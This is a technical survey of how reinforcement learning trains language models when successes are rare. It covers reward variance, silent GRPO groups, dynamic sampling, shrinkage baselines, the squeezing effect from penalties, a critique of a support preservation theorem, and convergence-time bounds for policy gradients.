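Razin and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can fail even when it doesn't depend on sampling a success. They used classification tasks with few possible answers, so they could compute the expected gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded only one label. For some examples, the rewarded label was not one of those the model had been trained on. Reinforcement learning failed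 to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the correct labels succeeded quickly.

In a simplified linear model, they also proved that reinforcement learning takes time that grows at least as fast as 1/STD(R)², while supervised training takes time at most proportional to log(1/STD(R)). When success is rare, STD(R)² is proportional to the starting probability of success, p. If p falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the lower bound for reinforcement learning grows a thousandfold, while the upper bound for supervised training only doubles.

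On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10. Common adjustments, namely higher learning rates, higher temperatures and entropy bonuses, all lowered the reward, to 0.08 at best. Supervised training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.54. These experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small language models by current standards, but the proof doesn't depend on model size.

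Later work extended the result from the gradient at one moment to the course of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives vanish, so a small gradient cannot grow quickly after a few steps. This puts a lower limit on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that variance can also collapse during training, when the policy concentrates on a mediocre response. This resembles the coverage collapse Huang and colleagues analyzed.

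*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) finds that, for a policy linear in fixed features, the reward variance also limits how sharply the objective curves, so training can take larger steps on prompts with low variance. GRPO makes the steps larger by dividing by the standard deviation, as long as the group contains a success.

### How much of a training run is silent

In a GRPO run on the MATH benchmark with groups of eight responses, Yu, Li and colleagues found that 58.8% of the 16,882 training steps produced a group with equal rewards (*EP-GRPO*, 2026). The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% near the end.

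They did not separate failures from successes, and the rise probably reflects problems the model had learned to solve every time. Qiying Yu and colleagues found that the number of all-correct prompts increased throughout training, and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) likewise attributes a steady fall in reward variance to prompts the model has mastered. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to log the share of silent groups from the first step. Developers would also have to count the all-failed groups separately to learn how many prompts are too hard.

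Bay and Yearick estimated the share for a much larger collection, Big-Math, using published results of 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at each of 215,608 problems. They calculated that 44% of groups would be silent at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and passed all 64 on 7.2%. They treat this 11.2% as silent at every group size. However, a problem the model failed 64 times could still have a success probability of up to 4.6% (at 95% confidence), so larger groups would probably include successes on some of these problems.

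Some prompts improve slowly even though they contribute to training updates. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counts how often prompts contributed to GRPO updates at G = 8. Prompts that improved slowly contributed 2.1 times per run on average, compared with 3.1 for learnable prompts and 5.3 for easy ones. Each of the 156 prompts in this analysis contributed at least once across the five runs, and 35 of them improved slowly despite contributing at least as often as the average learnable prompt.

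### Discarding silent groups

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which removes groups whose responses all succeed or all fail and draws more prompts until the batch is full. A full batch has 512 prompts with 16 responses each. When Qiying Yu and colleagues added dynamic sampling as the last of several changes to their recipe, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50%. The model also reached the same performance in less time than without dynamic sampling, because having more useful groups per step outweighed the extra sampling.

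This gain is not evidence that the model learned from prompts it had always failed. Dynamic sampling was meant mainly to replace all-correct groups, and an all-failed group contributes nothing whether the system keeps or discards it.

The benefit has also been inconsistent. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight increased the resources needed for training but did not improve accuracy. Its explanation is that dynamic sampling may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and keep the wrong ones. DAPO's rule drops whole groups of responses, so the experiment may have tested a different method.

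The amount of extra sampling depends on how many groups are silent. If 58.8% are, as in the MATH run, the system has to draw about 2.4 groups for every one it keeps. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) notes that repeated rounds of sampling also add delays, so it uses past steps to predict how many extra prompts to draw in a single round. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 candidate prompts for each place in the batch and leaves a place empty if too few produce mixed results.

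*Where Groups Split* (2026) uses a version that draws up to four more groups for a hard prompt before skipping it for that step. With groups of 16 and a success probability of 0.001 per response, four more groups would raise the chance of a signal from 1.6% to 7.7%.

### Which prompts the model learns from

Under dynamic sampling, a prompt's chance of entering the batch equals its chance of producing a mixed group. If half the prompts in a training set have a success probability of 50%, the other half have 0.1%, and each group has 16 rollouts, the hard prompts supply only 1.6% of the groups in the batch.

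Using the same small group size for every prompt biases training toward prompts of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) attributes this bias to discarding groups without signal, but hard prompts supply about 1.6% of the groups with signal either way. Without discarding, 256 of the 512 groups in a batch would come from hard prompts, but only about four of those would carry signal. With discarding, the system draws about 1,008 prompts to fill the batch, and about eight groups with signal come from hard prompts. Each step then includes twice as many rare successes but requires twice as much sampling.

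If the objective includes a KL penalty, the penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference model on prompts where every sampled response fails. Discarding those responses removes that pull. DAPO has no KL penalty, so this doesn't affect it.

The remaining groups can still be uneven. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports that many groups in software-repair tasks had only one success or one failure among eight rollouts. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the standard deviation in such a group is two-thirds of that in an evenly split group. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of rare successes on hard prompts, but this can help only after the model has sampled a success.

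A discarded prompt can return when the policy has improved. *ReNCE* (2026) describes this as an implicit curriculum, in which the hardest problems enter training late and the easiest drop out. ReNCE performed better when it used only prompts with at least half of their rollouts wrong than when it removed only silent groups. Permanently removing a prompt after one all-failed group would be much riskier, because it could exclude a problem that the policy sometimes solves. A prompt with a 1% success probability fails all 16 rollouts 85% of the time.

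Extra sampling can achieve little when successes are extremely rare. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) sampled responses to its 1,024 hardest picture-based Sudoku puzzles from a model that had not yet trained on easier ones. Every group that DAPO's rule discarded contained only failures, and quadrupling the group size reduced the share of discarded groups by only 0.5 percentage points. For a model that had first trained on the easier puzzles, the same increase reduced it by 21.3 points. Training on other prompts had made successes common enough to appear in larger groups.

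### Changing the baseline

Instead of discarding all-failed groups, a training system can compare them with something other than their own mean. Han, Zhou and colleagues do this in *EBPO* (2026) with a shrinkage baseline, a statistical estimate that pulls each group's noisy average toward the average over all prompts:

$$b = (1-S)\,\mu_{\mathrm{group}} + S\,\mu_{\mathrm{all}}, \qquad S = \frac{\sigma^2/G}{\sigma^2/G + \tau^2}$$

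The term σ² is the variance of individual rewards, and τ² is the variance of group averages across prompts. A smaller group has a less reliable average, so the overall average receives more weight. EBPO then standardizes the resulting advantages over the whole batch.

When every rollout fails, the group average is zero, so each rollout has an advantage of $-S\,\mu_{\mathrm{all}}$ before standardization. Suppose the overall success rate $\mu_{\mathrm{all}}$ is 40%, σ² is 0.24 and τ² is 0.12. With groups of eight, S is 0.2 and each failure has an advantage of −0.08. With groups of 32 and the same variances, the advantage is −0.024.

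Han and colleagues compared average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training Qwen3-8B with different group sizes.

| Group size | EBPO | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.4% | 58.7% | 52.6% |
| 8 | 65.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| 16 | 64.6% | 63.2% | 56.4% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 62.9% | 56.9% |

EBPO's large advantage at small group sizes disappears at 32, as the formula suggests. But GRPO's accuracy also fell by more than four points when the group size doubled from 4 to 8, which suggests that differences of several points may come from variation between training runs. On Qwen3-14B with a group size of 4, EBPO and DAPO both reached 61.3%, and GRPO reached 59.9%.

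The EBPO results above also depended on the order of the training prompts, which were sorted by topic. When Han and colleagues shuffled the prompts, EBPO's average with groups of four fell from 64.4% to 60.0% on the 8B model and from 61.4% to 59.9% on the 14B model. They argue that sorting makes the overall average a better guide to each prompt's difficulty. But within a single step, the formula uses the same S and the same overall average for every prompt, so an all-failed group gets the same penalty whether the prompt is easy or hard.

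The baseline also changes the advantages in mixed and all-correct groups, and Han and colleagues did not test the penalty for all-failed groups on its own, so their results don't show that the model learned anything useful from prompts on which every rollout failed.

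## Where the probability taken from failed responses goes

When a negative advantage lowers the probability of a failed response, the lost probability goes to other responses, some of which may be correct responses that the model has never sampled. Penalties could therefore make a correct response more likely even when no sampled response succeeded. How much an unsampled response gains depends on its probability and the penalized response's probability before the update.

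### The softmax update for a penalized token

When the sampler draws token y and the rollout has an advantage of −1, the logit update given earlier becomes

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - \pi(y)), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,\pi(v) \quad \text{for } v \ne y$$

The logit of every other token rises in proportion to that token's current probability, and these increases add up to the decrease in y's logit.

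Suppose a model solving an equation is about to choose its next operation. It writes "add" with a probability of 70%, "multiply" 29%, "subtract" just under 1%, and "factor" one in a million. The table shows the effect of one penalty with η = 1 on "add" or on "subtract", each starting from the original probabilities.

| Token | Before | After a penalty on "add" | After a penalty on "subtract" |
|---|---|---|---|
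| "add" | 70% | 56.6% | 78.3% |
| "multiply" | 29% | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| "subtract" | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.21% |
| "factor" | 1 in a million | 1.09 in a million | 0.56 in a million |

The penalty on "add" makes "multiply" 46% more likely and "factor" only 9% more likely. "Multiply" receives 99% of the probability that "add" lost. The logit of "factor" hardly changes, and its probability rises because the softmax denominator shrinks, which by itself raises every token's probability by the same proportion.

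This small gain doesn't last, because a second penalty on "add" would lower the probability of "factor" by about 2%. "Multiply" is now nearly as common as "add", and its rising logit makes the denominator grow again.

For small steps, the change in the log-probability of an unpenalized token is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(v) \approx \eta \left( \pi(v) + \pi(y) - \sum_u \pi(u)^2 \right)$$

The sum is the chance that two independent samples from the distribution agree, which is 0.574 here. A token gains probability only if its own probability plus that of the penalized token exceeds the sum. A penalty on "add" meets this condition for every other token. A penalty on "subtract" meets it only for "add", so "multiply" loses a quarter of its probability and "factor" loses 44%, although neither appeared in the failed response.

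### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named the pattern in the last column the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove that in a simple softmax classifier, a negative gradient always lowers the probability of the penalized label and always raises the probability of the most likely remaining label. The other labels tend to lose probability, and they lose more when the penalized label was already unlikely and when the distribution is concentrated on a few labels.

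Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. They studied the off-policy form, in which the responses come from a fixed dataset rather than from the model, so the model often gives both a low probability. They trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 such pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. The preferred responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all became less likely.

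The probability went to the tokens that the model already considered most probable at each position of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, though they did not necessarily form a good answer.

If the cause is that the rejected responses are too improbable, making them more probable before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then ran DPO. The other responses lost probability more slowly than in the ordinary pipeline. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the ordinary pipeline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

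Later work also finds that the choice of failures matters. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing in DPO to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates from the preferred ones. DPO is supposed to reduce its updates on such pairs, but often doesn't reduce them enough. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. It trains a separate model to write plausible failures.

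### Penalties on a model's own samples

In RLVR, the failed responses are sampled from the policy itself, so penalties fall mostly on tokens to which it assigns high probability. In the table, a penalty on "add" raises the probability of "factor", while a penalty on "multiply" or "subtract" lowers it. If every response fails and receives the same penalty, the policy samples "add" just often enough that, for small steps, these gains and losses cancel on average. A constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged for the same reason.

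A systematic change appears only when some responses succeed and escape the penalty. Consider a tabular policy with success probability s, trained by plain policy gradient on its failures alone. The score of a correct response with probability p then changes on average by

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \eta\, p\,(1 - s)$$

per rollout, so a very rare correct response gains very little. Training only on successes, with a reward of 1, gives exactly the same average, because the two rewards differ only by a constant.

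Rewarding only successes and penalizing only failures raise the score of a rare correct response by the same amount on average, but when only successes are rewarded, individual updates can lower it. Suppose a policy gives a wrong response 50% of the time, a common correct response 40% and a rarer correct one 10%. With rewards for success only, the rarer response's score falls by 0.1η whenever the policy samples the common one and rises by 0.9η whenever it samples the rarer one. With penalties for failure only, the score rises by 0.1η whenever the policy samples the wrong response and never falls. The average change is 0.05η per rollout in both cases. But with rewards only, the score may fall many times before the policy samples the rarer response, and each fall makes the policy less likely to sample it.

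The common correct response gains 0.2η per rollout under either scheme, four times as much as the rarer one. Penalties therefore also raise common solutions more than rare ones, though with less noise.

### Training on failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of the update separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, drawing eight rollouts for each problem. They updated one version of the model only on correct rollouts and another only on wrong ones. They also trained the model with ordinary GRPO and PPO, then drew 256 responses to each test problem.

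| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |

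Training only on failures raised the model's pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO did. Penalizing wrong responses can evidently make correct ones much more likely, even when correct ones are never rewarded.

A model can gain at pass@1 without finding solutions that the base model lacked. At 256 samples, training only on failures matched the base model on MATH and AMC23. It was ahead on AIME 2025 by two problems out of 30, a difference that chance could easily produce. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine what the model already knows rather than introduce new behavior, which fits an update that favors common alternatives.

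The clearer result is that training on successes only lowered pass@256 on MATH by 5.7 points from the base model's score. It also quickly reduced the entropy of the next-token distribution, while training on failures kept entropy close to the base model's level. Both versions would have the same average update under a plain policy gradient, so something else must cause the difference. Sampling noise is one candidate, for the reason given above. Two other choices by Zhu and colleagues could also contribute: they averaged the loss over the tokens of each response, which gives short and long responses different weights, and they took several steps on each batch.

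Zhu and colleagues also trained a second model, Qwen3-4B, to test whether training could bring out an ability that was already present. The model has a "thinking" mode with long reasoning, which they switched off during training. Training only on failures brought its MATH score to 94.0% with one sample and 98.0% with 64, about the same as the untrained model reached with thinking switched on. Training only on successes brought no improvement. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rewards reinforced the initially dominant mode of answering, whereas penalties let the model shift to the other mode.

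They argue that penalties preserve knowledge because each penalty lowers a sampled token's logit in proportion to 1 − π(y), where π(y) is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 99.9% loses only 0.001η from its logit when it appears in a failed response, so ordinary grammar survives many penalties. Performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on failures only, so the protection is incomplete. Keeping the rewards for success but multiplying them by 0.1 avoided this decline and gave the best pass@256 on AIME 2025, at 56.7%.

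### Whether squeezing limits RLVR

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) includes GRPO among the methods whose negative gradients could cause squeezing. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing does occur in GRPO and keeps the model from exploring. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 problems and measured pass@128 on AIME 2025 every 100 steps. Pass@128 did not rise steadily in any of the three runs.

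That result is consistent with squeezing but could have other causes. Huo and colleagues did not train without the penalties, and the results of Zhu and colleagues are evidence against squeezing, since pass@256 fell most when there were no penalties. A score based on 30 problems would also fluctuate between checkpoints even if the model stopped changing.

Their remedy is more informative about what might help. Between stages of GRPO, the model trains to imitate a selection of its own earlier rollouts, favoring those it assigned low probability. Most of the selected rollouts are failures, so imitating them partly reverses the penalties. On BRUMO, another mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a pass@128 of 63.3% with this method, compared with 53.3% with GRPO alone. However, ordinary imitation of varied responses could also produce such a gain, regardless of what had narrowed the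 distribution.

Squeezing is well established for off-policy DPO, where the penalized responses are often ones the model would rarely write. It must also occur on individual updates in RLVR, because the same softmax formula applies. But the evidence so far doesn't show that it is the main cause of lost diversity there.

### The empirical support preservation theorem

If penalties can raise the probability of unsampled responses, a proof that those responses stay rare has to bound the increase. Wu and colleagues try to do this in their proof of Theorem C.3, the empirical support preservation theorem discussed earlier. Under this theorem, a correct response whose probability starts below a small threshold ε stays below it.

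The proof separates rewards from penalties, as Zhu and colleagues do. It takes a correct response that starts at or below ε to be too rare to be sampled as a success, so rewards contribute nothing to it and only penalties on other responses can raise it. For a single position, Wu and colleagues show that one penalty multiplies the probability of a token by at most $e^{2\eta}$. After K updates the limit is $e^{2\eta K}$. A response of T tokens is a product of T such probabilities, so

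$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \le \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{2\eta T K} \le \epsilon\, e^{2\eta T K}$$

In the last step, Wu and colleagues let ε approach zero. With T and K fixed, the right-hand side also approaches zero. They call it negligible and conclude that the response is still outside the effective support.

The limit for a single penalty is correct, and even generous. Wu and colleagues take their gradient from Zhu and colleagues, who differentiate the probability of the sampled token where a policy gradient differentiates its logarithm. This makes each penalty smaller by a factor of π(y). With the logarithm, the increase in the log-probability of any other token a is at most

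$$\eta \left( \pi(a) + \pi(y) - \sum_u \pi(u)^2 \right) \le \frac{\eta}{2}$$

because the sum includes π(a)² and π(y)², and p − p² is never more than 1/4. In the table, "multiply" rose by a factor of 1.46, against a maximum of $e^{1/2}$, or 1.65. The errors are in the steps before and after this limit.

### Rare responses do get sampled

The proof leaves out the chance of sampling a rare response, but that chance adds up over a whole run and over many such responses. The earlier question has 10,000 correct responses, each with a probability of one in a million and all outside the effective support. A run that visits this question 100 times, with 16 rollouts each time, would draw about 16 correct responses, and the chance of drawing none is about one in ten million. Each correct response drawn is rewarded directly, which is impossible under the proof's assumptions.

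Rewarding one response can also raise the probability of another. In the example with two-digit primes, a reward for "71" also raised the probability of "73", which begins with the same token. The proof sets such gains to zero. It also doesn't cover the changes caused by shared parameters, since it assumes the logits at each position can change independently.

### The limit is too large to exclude anything

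Suppose η is 0.001, the response has 1,000 tokens and training makes 100 updates. Then 2ηTK is 200, and the theorem allows the probability to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶. Multiplying any threshold that an experimenter could use by this factor gives a limit far above 1, which every probability satisfies. The tighter limit of η/2 per token reduces the factor to $e^{50}$, about 5 × 10²¹. Even this limit guarantees that a response's probability stays under 0.00037, the detection threshold for 8,192 samples, only if it starts below about 7 × 10⁻²⁶.

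Penalties are unlikely to cause growth anywhere near this large. Growth would reach the limit only if every update penalized a competing token at all 1,000 positions of the response, and the policy almost never generates enough of such a rare response for that to happen. The proof needs a much smaller limit that accounts for this, but doesn't provide one.

Some individual responses are so rare that they would remain negligible even if their probability rose by a factor of $e^{200}$. At the 0.44 nats per token of *ProRL*'s base model, a typical response of 1,000 tokens has a log-probability of about −440. The theorem allows an increase of at most 2ηK nats per token, which is 0.2 after 100 updates. After 220 updates the limit reaches 0.44, and the theorem no longer rules out the response becoming likely, however long it is.

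Letting the threshold ε approach zero doesn't solve the problem, because a rarer response can still cross the lower threshold. The number of samples fixes ε, and the theorem compares the policy before and after training at that same ε, so a response that starts slightly below it needs only a slight increase in probability to cross it. Suppose that "factor" in the earlier table is a complete correct answer and ε is 1.05 in a million. One penalty on "add" raises the probability of "factor" from 1 to 1.09 in a million, which puts it in the effective support even though it was never sampled.

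In the October 2026 text of the paper, Wu and colleagues write that training can raise the probability of responses too rare to observe and make them accessible in practice. Theorem C.3 was meant to exclude this possibility.

### A weaker statement that holds

A limit on speed survives. Suppose no update changes any logit by more than δ. The softmax then multiplies each token's probability by at most $e^{2\delta}$, so after K updates

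$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \le \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{2\delta T K}$$

for any response of up to T tokens. This holds for rewards as well as penalties, and for networks with shared parameters, because δ measures how far the logits actually move. Adding up the correct responses gives the same limit for the success probability of a question.

The assumption that the model never samples a success can then become a statement about chance. If the success probability starts at $s_0$ and training draws N rollouts on the question, the chance of even one success is at most

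$$N\, s_0\, e^{2\delta T K}$$

With a starting success probability of 10⁻¹², 1,600 rollouts and total growth of at most a thousandfold, this chance is below two in a million, so the question will almost certainly stay unsolved. If the success probability starts at one in 10,000, the same expression gives 160, which sets no useful limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

The guarantee applies only to training that barely changes the model. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the growth factor stays below a thousand only if δK, the total movement allowed for any logit, is below about 0.0035. Doubling the odds of one token against another requires moving a logit by at least 0.35.

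## How fast a rare correct response can grow

Capping how far each update moves the logits limits how fast the probability of a rare correct response can grow, but the actual growth may be far slower. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in a million attempts. With exact gradients and a tabular policy, raising its success probability to one half takes between 14 and 500,000 units of training time, depending on how the algorithm turns the gradient into an update. When gradients are estimated from samples, training must also wait for the first success, and none of these update rules shortens that wait.

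### Three growth rates with exact gradients

Suppose a tabular policy chooses between a correct response, with probability p, and a wrong one. The correct response earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Training uses the exact gradient and no KL penalty. The learning rate η is small enough to treat training as continuous, with one unit of time equal to 1/η updates.

The average reward is p. Its derivative is p(1 − p) with respect to the correct response's score and −p(1 − p) with respect to the wrong one's. The log-odds of a correct response, $u = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the difference between the two scores, so

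$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2p(1-p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{du}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2$$

The small factor p enters twice. The gradient moves the scores in proportion to p, and a given change in the scores then changes a small probability only in proportion to its size. Integrating from a starting probability $p_0$ gives the time to reach one half:

$$T = \int_{p_0}^{1/2} \frac{dp}{2p^2(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{2p_0} - \frac{1}{2(1-p_0)} + \log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} \approx \frac{1}{2p_0}$$

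Dividing the gradient by the exact standard deviation of the reward, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, changes the speed of the log-odds to $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The time becomes

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}} - \sqrt{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_0}}$$

The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution, not the scores. For a tabular softmax policy, it adds ηR(y) to the score of every response y. Mei, Xiao and colleagues note in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* that this removes the factor π(y) from the ordinary gradient and is equivalent to mirror descent (mirror ascent when maximizing) with a KL penalty toward the current policy. The log-odds then rise at a constant speed of 1, and T is $\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$.

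| Update with exact gradients | Speed of the log-odds | Time from 1 in 100 | From 1 in a million | From 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 2p(1 − p) | 54 | 500,000 | 500 million |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 2√(p(1 − p)) | 9.8 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Natural gradient | 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 20.7 |

All three updates increase the same objective and start from the same support. They also follow the same path, because with only two responses the policy can only move along a line. To go from one in a million to one half, the log-odds must rise by 13.8. Their initial speed is 0.000002 under the plain gradient, 0.002 after division by the standard deviation, and 1 under the natural gradient. The slow growth therefore comes from how the algorithm measures a step. When successes are rare, changing the scores hardly changes the average reward, so the plain gradient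 is tiny.

The natural gradient multiplies the odds of success by $e^t$ in time t, so the times it takes to reach 50% success match the values of β at which the tilted optimum reaches 50%.

### More than two responses

The two-response problem leaves out how probability is spread among correct and wrong responses. Suppose there are m equally likely correct responses and n equally likely wrong ones, each with its own score. The success probability s then grows at the rate

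$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s^2(1-s)^2\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With one correct response and many wrong ones, growth takes twice as long as in the table. It takes far longer when there are also many correct responses. The earlier question with 10,000 correct responses, each with a probability of one in a million, has a success probability of 1%. If the other 99% is spread over 990,000 equally rare wrong responses, the plain gradient needs about 1.07 million units to reach 50%, compared with 54 if one correct response has the 1% and one wrong response has the 99%. The natural gradient takes 4.6 units in both cases.

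Language models avoid much of this slowdown because different wordings share tokens and parameters. Suppose a correct response requires L choices with two options each, the right option at choice i has probability $q_i$, and every other route fails. If each choice has its own pair of scores, the response's probability p grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2 \sum_{i=1}^{L} (1-q_i)^2$$

For the earlier solution with twenty choices, each of probability 0.3, the sum is 9.8, so the solution starts growing about ten times as fast as a response with a single score and the same overall probability. The rate is still proportional to p², so building a response token by token doesn't by itself remove the dependence on 1/p.

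### The wait for a success

An algorithm that learns from rollouts also has to wait for its first success, which takes about 1/(Gp) steps on average when the success probability p is small. With a group size G of 16 and a success probability of one in a million, that is 62,500 steps, or a million rollouts.

This wait is the same for all three updates. Dividing by the exact standard deviation would multiply the weight of a success by 1,000. A sampled natural gradient divides the reward by the probability of the sampled response, so it would multiply the weight by a million. Either update could make the response dominant after a single success, but neither can make that success happen sooner. Only an algorithm that can calculate the gradient without sampling could achieve the times of 1,000 and 14 units.

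GRPO divides by a standard deviation estimated from the group. When p is small, this speeds up expected growth by a factor of only about $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 3.87 for a group of 16. In the continuous approximation, the time to grow from one in a million falls from 500,000 units to about 129,000, still far more than the 1,000 needed with the exact standard deviation. Groups would have to be much larger than 1/p to get the full speedup.

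Individual runs progress in jumps. In the two-response problem, at a learning rate of 1, a single success in a group of 16 multiplies the odds of a correct response by 1.62, and the average wait for the next success falls by the same factor. The waits add up to about 163,000 steps before the response becomes common, or about 565,000 without normalization. A higher learning rate reduces both totals toward 62,500 steps, the average wait for the first success, but not below it.

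The first success matters even more when a response consists of many choices. In the solution with twenty choices, at the same learning rate and group size, one success raises the probability of the right option at every choice from 30% to about 37.6%, which makes the whole solution about 90 times as likely. (This ignores the changes from failed rollouts, which are smaller and average out to about zero.) All the later waits together add only about 1% to the first wait, which is about 1.8 billion steps because the solution starts with a probability of 3.5 in 100 billion.

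These calculations leave out clipping, which limits each increase in the correct response's probability. They also leave out the effect of training on other prompts, which can shorten or lengthen the wait before the correct response is first sampled.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the plain gradient does eventually reach the best response. For a tabular policy on one prompt, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 2/5, the average reward after t updates falls short of the maximum by at most

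$$\frac{5}{c^2\, t}$$

where c is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point during training. They show that c is always positive. They also prove that the shortfall eventually shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t.

The bound can greatly overstate the number of updates needed. In the two-response problem, c equals $p_0$, so when $p_0$ is one in a million, the bound guarantees 50% success only after 10¹³ updates. The exact formula gives about 1.25 million updates at the same learning rate.

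With graded rewards, c can also be much smaller than the starting probability. Mei, Xiao and colleagues give an example with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it was close to the optimum after 100 updates. When the first two probabilities were swapped, it needed more than 7,000 updates, and the score of the second-best action initially rose more than four times as fast as that of the best one. This is a milder form of the coverage collapse that Huang and colleagues analyzed, which cannot happen on a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards.

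*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* gives a lower bound that resembles the two-response calculation. For any learning rate up to 1, there are starting policies that stay near a worse action for at least

$$\frac{C}{\Delta\, p_0}$$

updates. Here Δ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best actions, $p_0$ is the best action's starting probability and C is a positive constant. In simulations where all the worse actions had the same reward, the escape time was close to inversely proportional to $p_0$. The paper also reports that larger learning rates and normalized gradients did not work well even on simple problems.

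An entropy bonus is another common remedy. Mei and colleagues prove that it makes convergence exponentially fast, though to a slightly different policy and at a rate that depends on the smallest probability any response has during training. In the two-response problem, a bonus of strength τ changes the speed of the log-odds u to $2p(1-p)(1-\tau u)$. With τ = 0.1 and a starting probability of one in a million, growth is initially 2.4 times as fast as without the bonus, but still proportional to p.

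Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, change the gradient itself. They multiply each term by a gate that depends on the response's advantage and on how improbable it is. In the limiting version, the gate discards every term with a negative advantage. If the policy starts near a worse response j, and the best response has at least 1/K of the remaining probability, it catches up with j or leaves the region covered by the theorem within a time of

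$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\, \varepsilon_0} \log\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(\text{best})}$$

K is the number of responses, Δ is now the difference in reward between the best response and j, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the total starting probability of every response except j. Mei and Osband describe this bound as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio, but $\varepsilon_0$ can also be tiny. In the two-response problem, $\varepsilon_0$ equals $p_0$, and the bound is about 110 million units when $p_0$ is one in a million. The gate doesn't help there, because the log-odds rise at a rate of $2p(1-p)^2$, slightly slower than under the plain gradient. It helps when responses worse than j keep the policy near j. Mei and Osband also construct a case with shared parameters in which their update can settle on a suboptimal policy. In a small neural network trained to classify handwritten digits, however, the update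 recovered from bad starts faster than the plain gradient.

### Exponential time over a sequence of decisions

A policy gradient can be slow even when no choice is rare at the start. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with many states, which are the situations in which the policy has to choose an action. Each state offers at most three actions, and the policy starts by choosing among them with equal probability. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much, so only about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. With exact gradients, the number of updates needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at least

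$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\, |S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where |S| is the number of states and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The theorem requires a γ above 0.96, a sufficiently small learning rate and a large number of states.

The delay comes from a chain of key states in which learning at one state depends on what the policy has learned at earlier ones. The time for each key state is at least proportional to the 1.5 power of the time for the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if the first state took 1,000 updates, the third would take about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million, and the seventh 13 billion.

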